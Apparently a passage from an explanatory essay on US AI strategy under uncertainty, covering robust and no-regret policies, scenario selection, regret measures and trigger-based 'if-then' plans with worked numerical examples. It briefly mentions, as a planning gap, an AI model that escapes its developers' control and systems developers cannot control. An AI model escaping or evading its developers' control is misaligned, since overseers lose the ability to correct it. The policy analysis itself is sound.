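Their robust policies mostly help a government learn faster and respond better. This is a large part of why the policies are robust, but it also means they don't settle what the government should do with what it learns. The same may be true of the "no-regret" steps in Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), which sets out six possible strategies and then suggests these steps as a foundation.

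In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further. They think an all-out race is dangerous in itself, because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or limit the pace of progress. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

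If AGI Rideout worked, the size of the lead would matter less, because a rival that got ahead would gain less from being ahead. AGI Rideout would probably do less to reduce the importance of alignment difficulty, since defences against a foreign military may be little help against an AI system that its American developers can't control.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar case for resilience against accidents and misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents. A rival starts two years later and gains the same 100 but loses only 20. Eight years after the leader started, both have accumulated 480 units, and the rival is ahead from then on. Jackson expects resilience to become more important as the risks become more severe and spread more easily.

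Another RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", aims to keep options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the five uncertainties behind it:

- how close AI is to becoming so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage
- whether a country can suppress domestic or rival AI programmes

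RAND also describes seven archetypal strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a global moratorium. With two states for each of the five uncertainties, a full map would have 32 cells, and rating every strategy in every cell would require 224 ratings. RAND recommends investing now in measures that would preserve the choice between strategies, such as AI safety, technology to verify possible agreements and plans for emergencies.

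Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that this would be expensive. The options may also conflict, because China may become less willing to agree to a moratorium if the United States builds the lead it would need for dominance.

### Doing well in most scenarios

A policy can do well in most futures and still be a poor choice. Suppose one policy causes no loss in 95 of 100 equally likely futures, but a loss of 1,000 units in each of the other five. A second policy causes a loss of 20 units in every future. The first policy's average loss is 50 units, compared with 20 for the second. This matters for AI because the few futures that defeat a generally sensible policy could include human extinction. Measuring regret helps because it accounts for the size of a loss, but only if the chosen measure gives extinction enough weight.

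Robustness also depends on which scenarios are included. To test the case for resilience, Jackson deliberately chose four scenarios between radical abundance and catastrophe, so they can't show whether resilience would be enough in the worst cases.

A computer-generated list has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the range of each variable, and that choice alone can make a policy look more robust. In the example with 1,000 runs, copying took up to 20 months. If the map maker had allowed up to 40, only about 90 runs would have fallen inside the box. With the same failure rates inside and outside the box, the policy would have failed in about 13 per cent of all runs instead of 20, and the box's coverage would have dropped from 75 to about 57 per cent.

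But the conditions in the box would still be weak inspections and copying in less than nine months. A map maker should therefore trust the conditions a search finds more than the percentage of runs in which a policy succeeds.

### Plans with triggers

Keeping options open is useful only if someone eventually chooses one. A plan with triggers states in advance which observations should lead to which actions. RAND describes such adaptive plans as a combination of near-term actions, signposts to monitor and deferred actions. One example is the safety valve, which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) presents as a way for a climate policy to ensure that emissions fall without costing too much.

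Planners can put off estimating a variable by setting a trigger, a condition that will prompt them to act. For example, a government doesn't have to settle today how soon AI will automate research if it can decide now what to do when that happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

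The right trigger depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses, but the government has to build the programmes in advance because they take years to set up.

AI companies already use triggers. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all require stricter safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But these thresholds are internal to each company and treat each type of hazard separately. They don't specify a response to some cases, such as a model that escapes but can't improve itself.

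Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of "if-then" plans, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies describe in advance what they would do in certain scenarios. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own triggers were met.

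### Acting in time

Suppose evaluators need one month to confirm that an AI system has crossed a threshold, governments need three months to agree on a response, and inspectors need a year to set up monitoring. The trigger then has to come at least 16 months before the danger, and the plan fails if takeoff is too fast to allow that.

Takeoff speed therefore stays on the map even when a policy uses triggers, because planners still have to judge today whether there will be enough time between the signal and the danger. They can reduce the time they need by doing the slow work first, so that four months of warning is enough if monitoring is already in place. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest timelines.

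People may also disagree about how much time is left after a trigger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of general AI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected that the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

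Policy may not change even when a signal arrives in time. AI systems have passed professional examinations, and tests that were meant to stay hard for years have become too easy for them, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They are therefore wary of automatic "trip wires" and would use indicators to guide continuing assessment. This avoids locking in a bad response but loses much of the speed that makes triggers attractive.

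False alarms make a trigger harder to rely on. Suppose 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The test will flag eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and miss the other two dangerous ones. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up.

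Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which groups had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Nobody knows exactly where the danger threshold for AI lies, so governments that share a goal may still struggle to agree on a trigger and pay for the preparations it requires.
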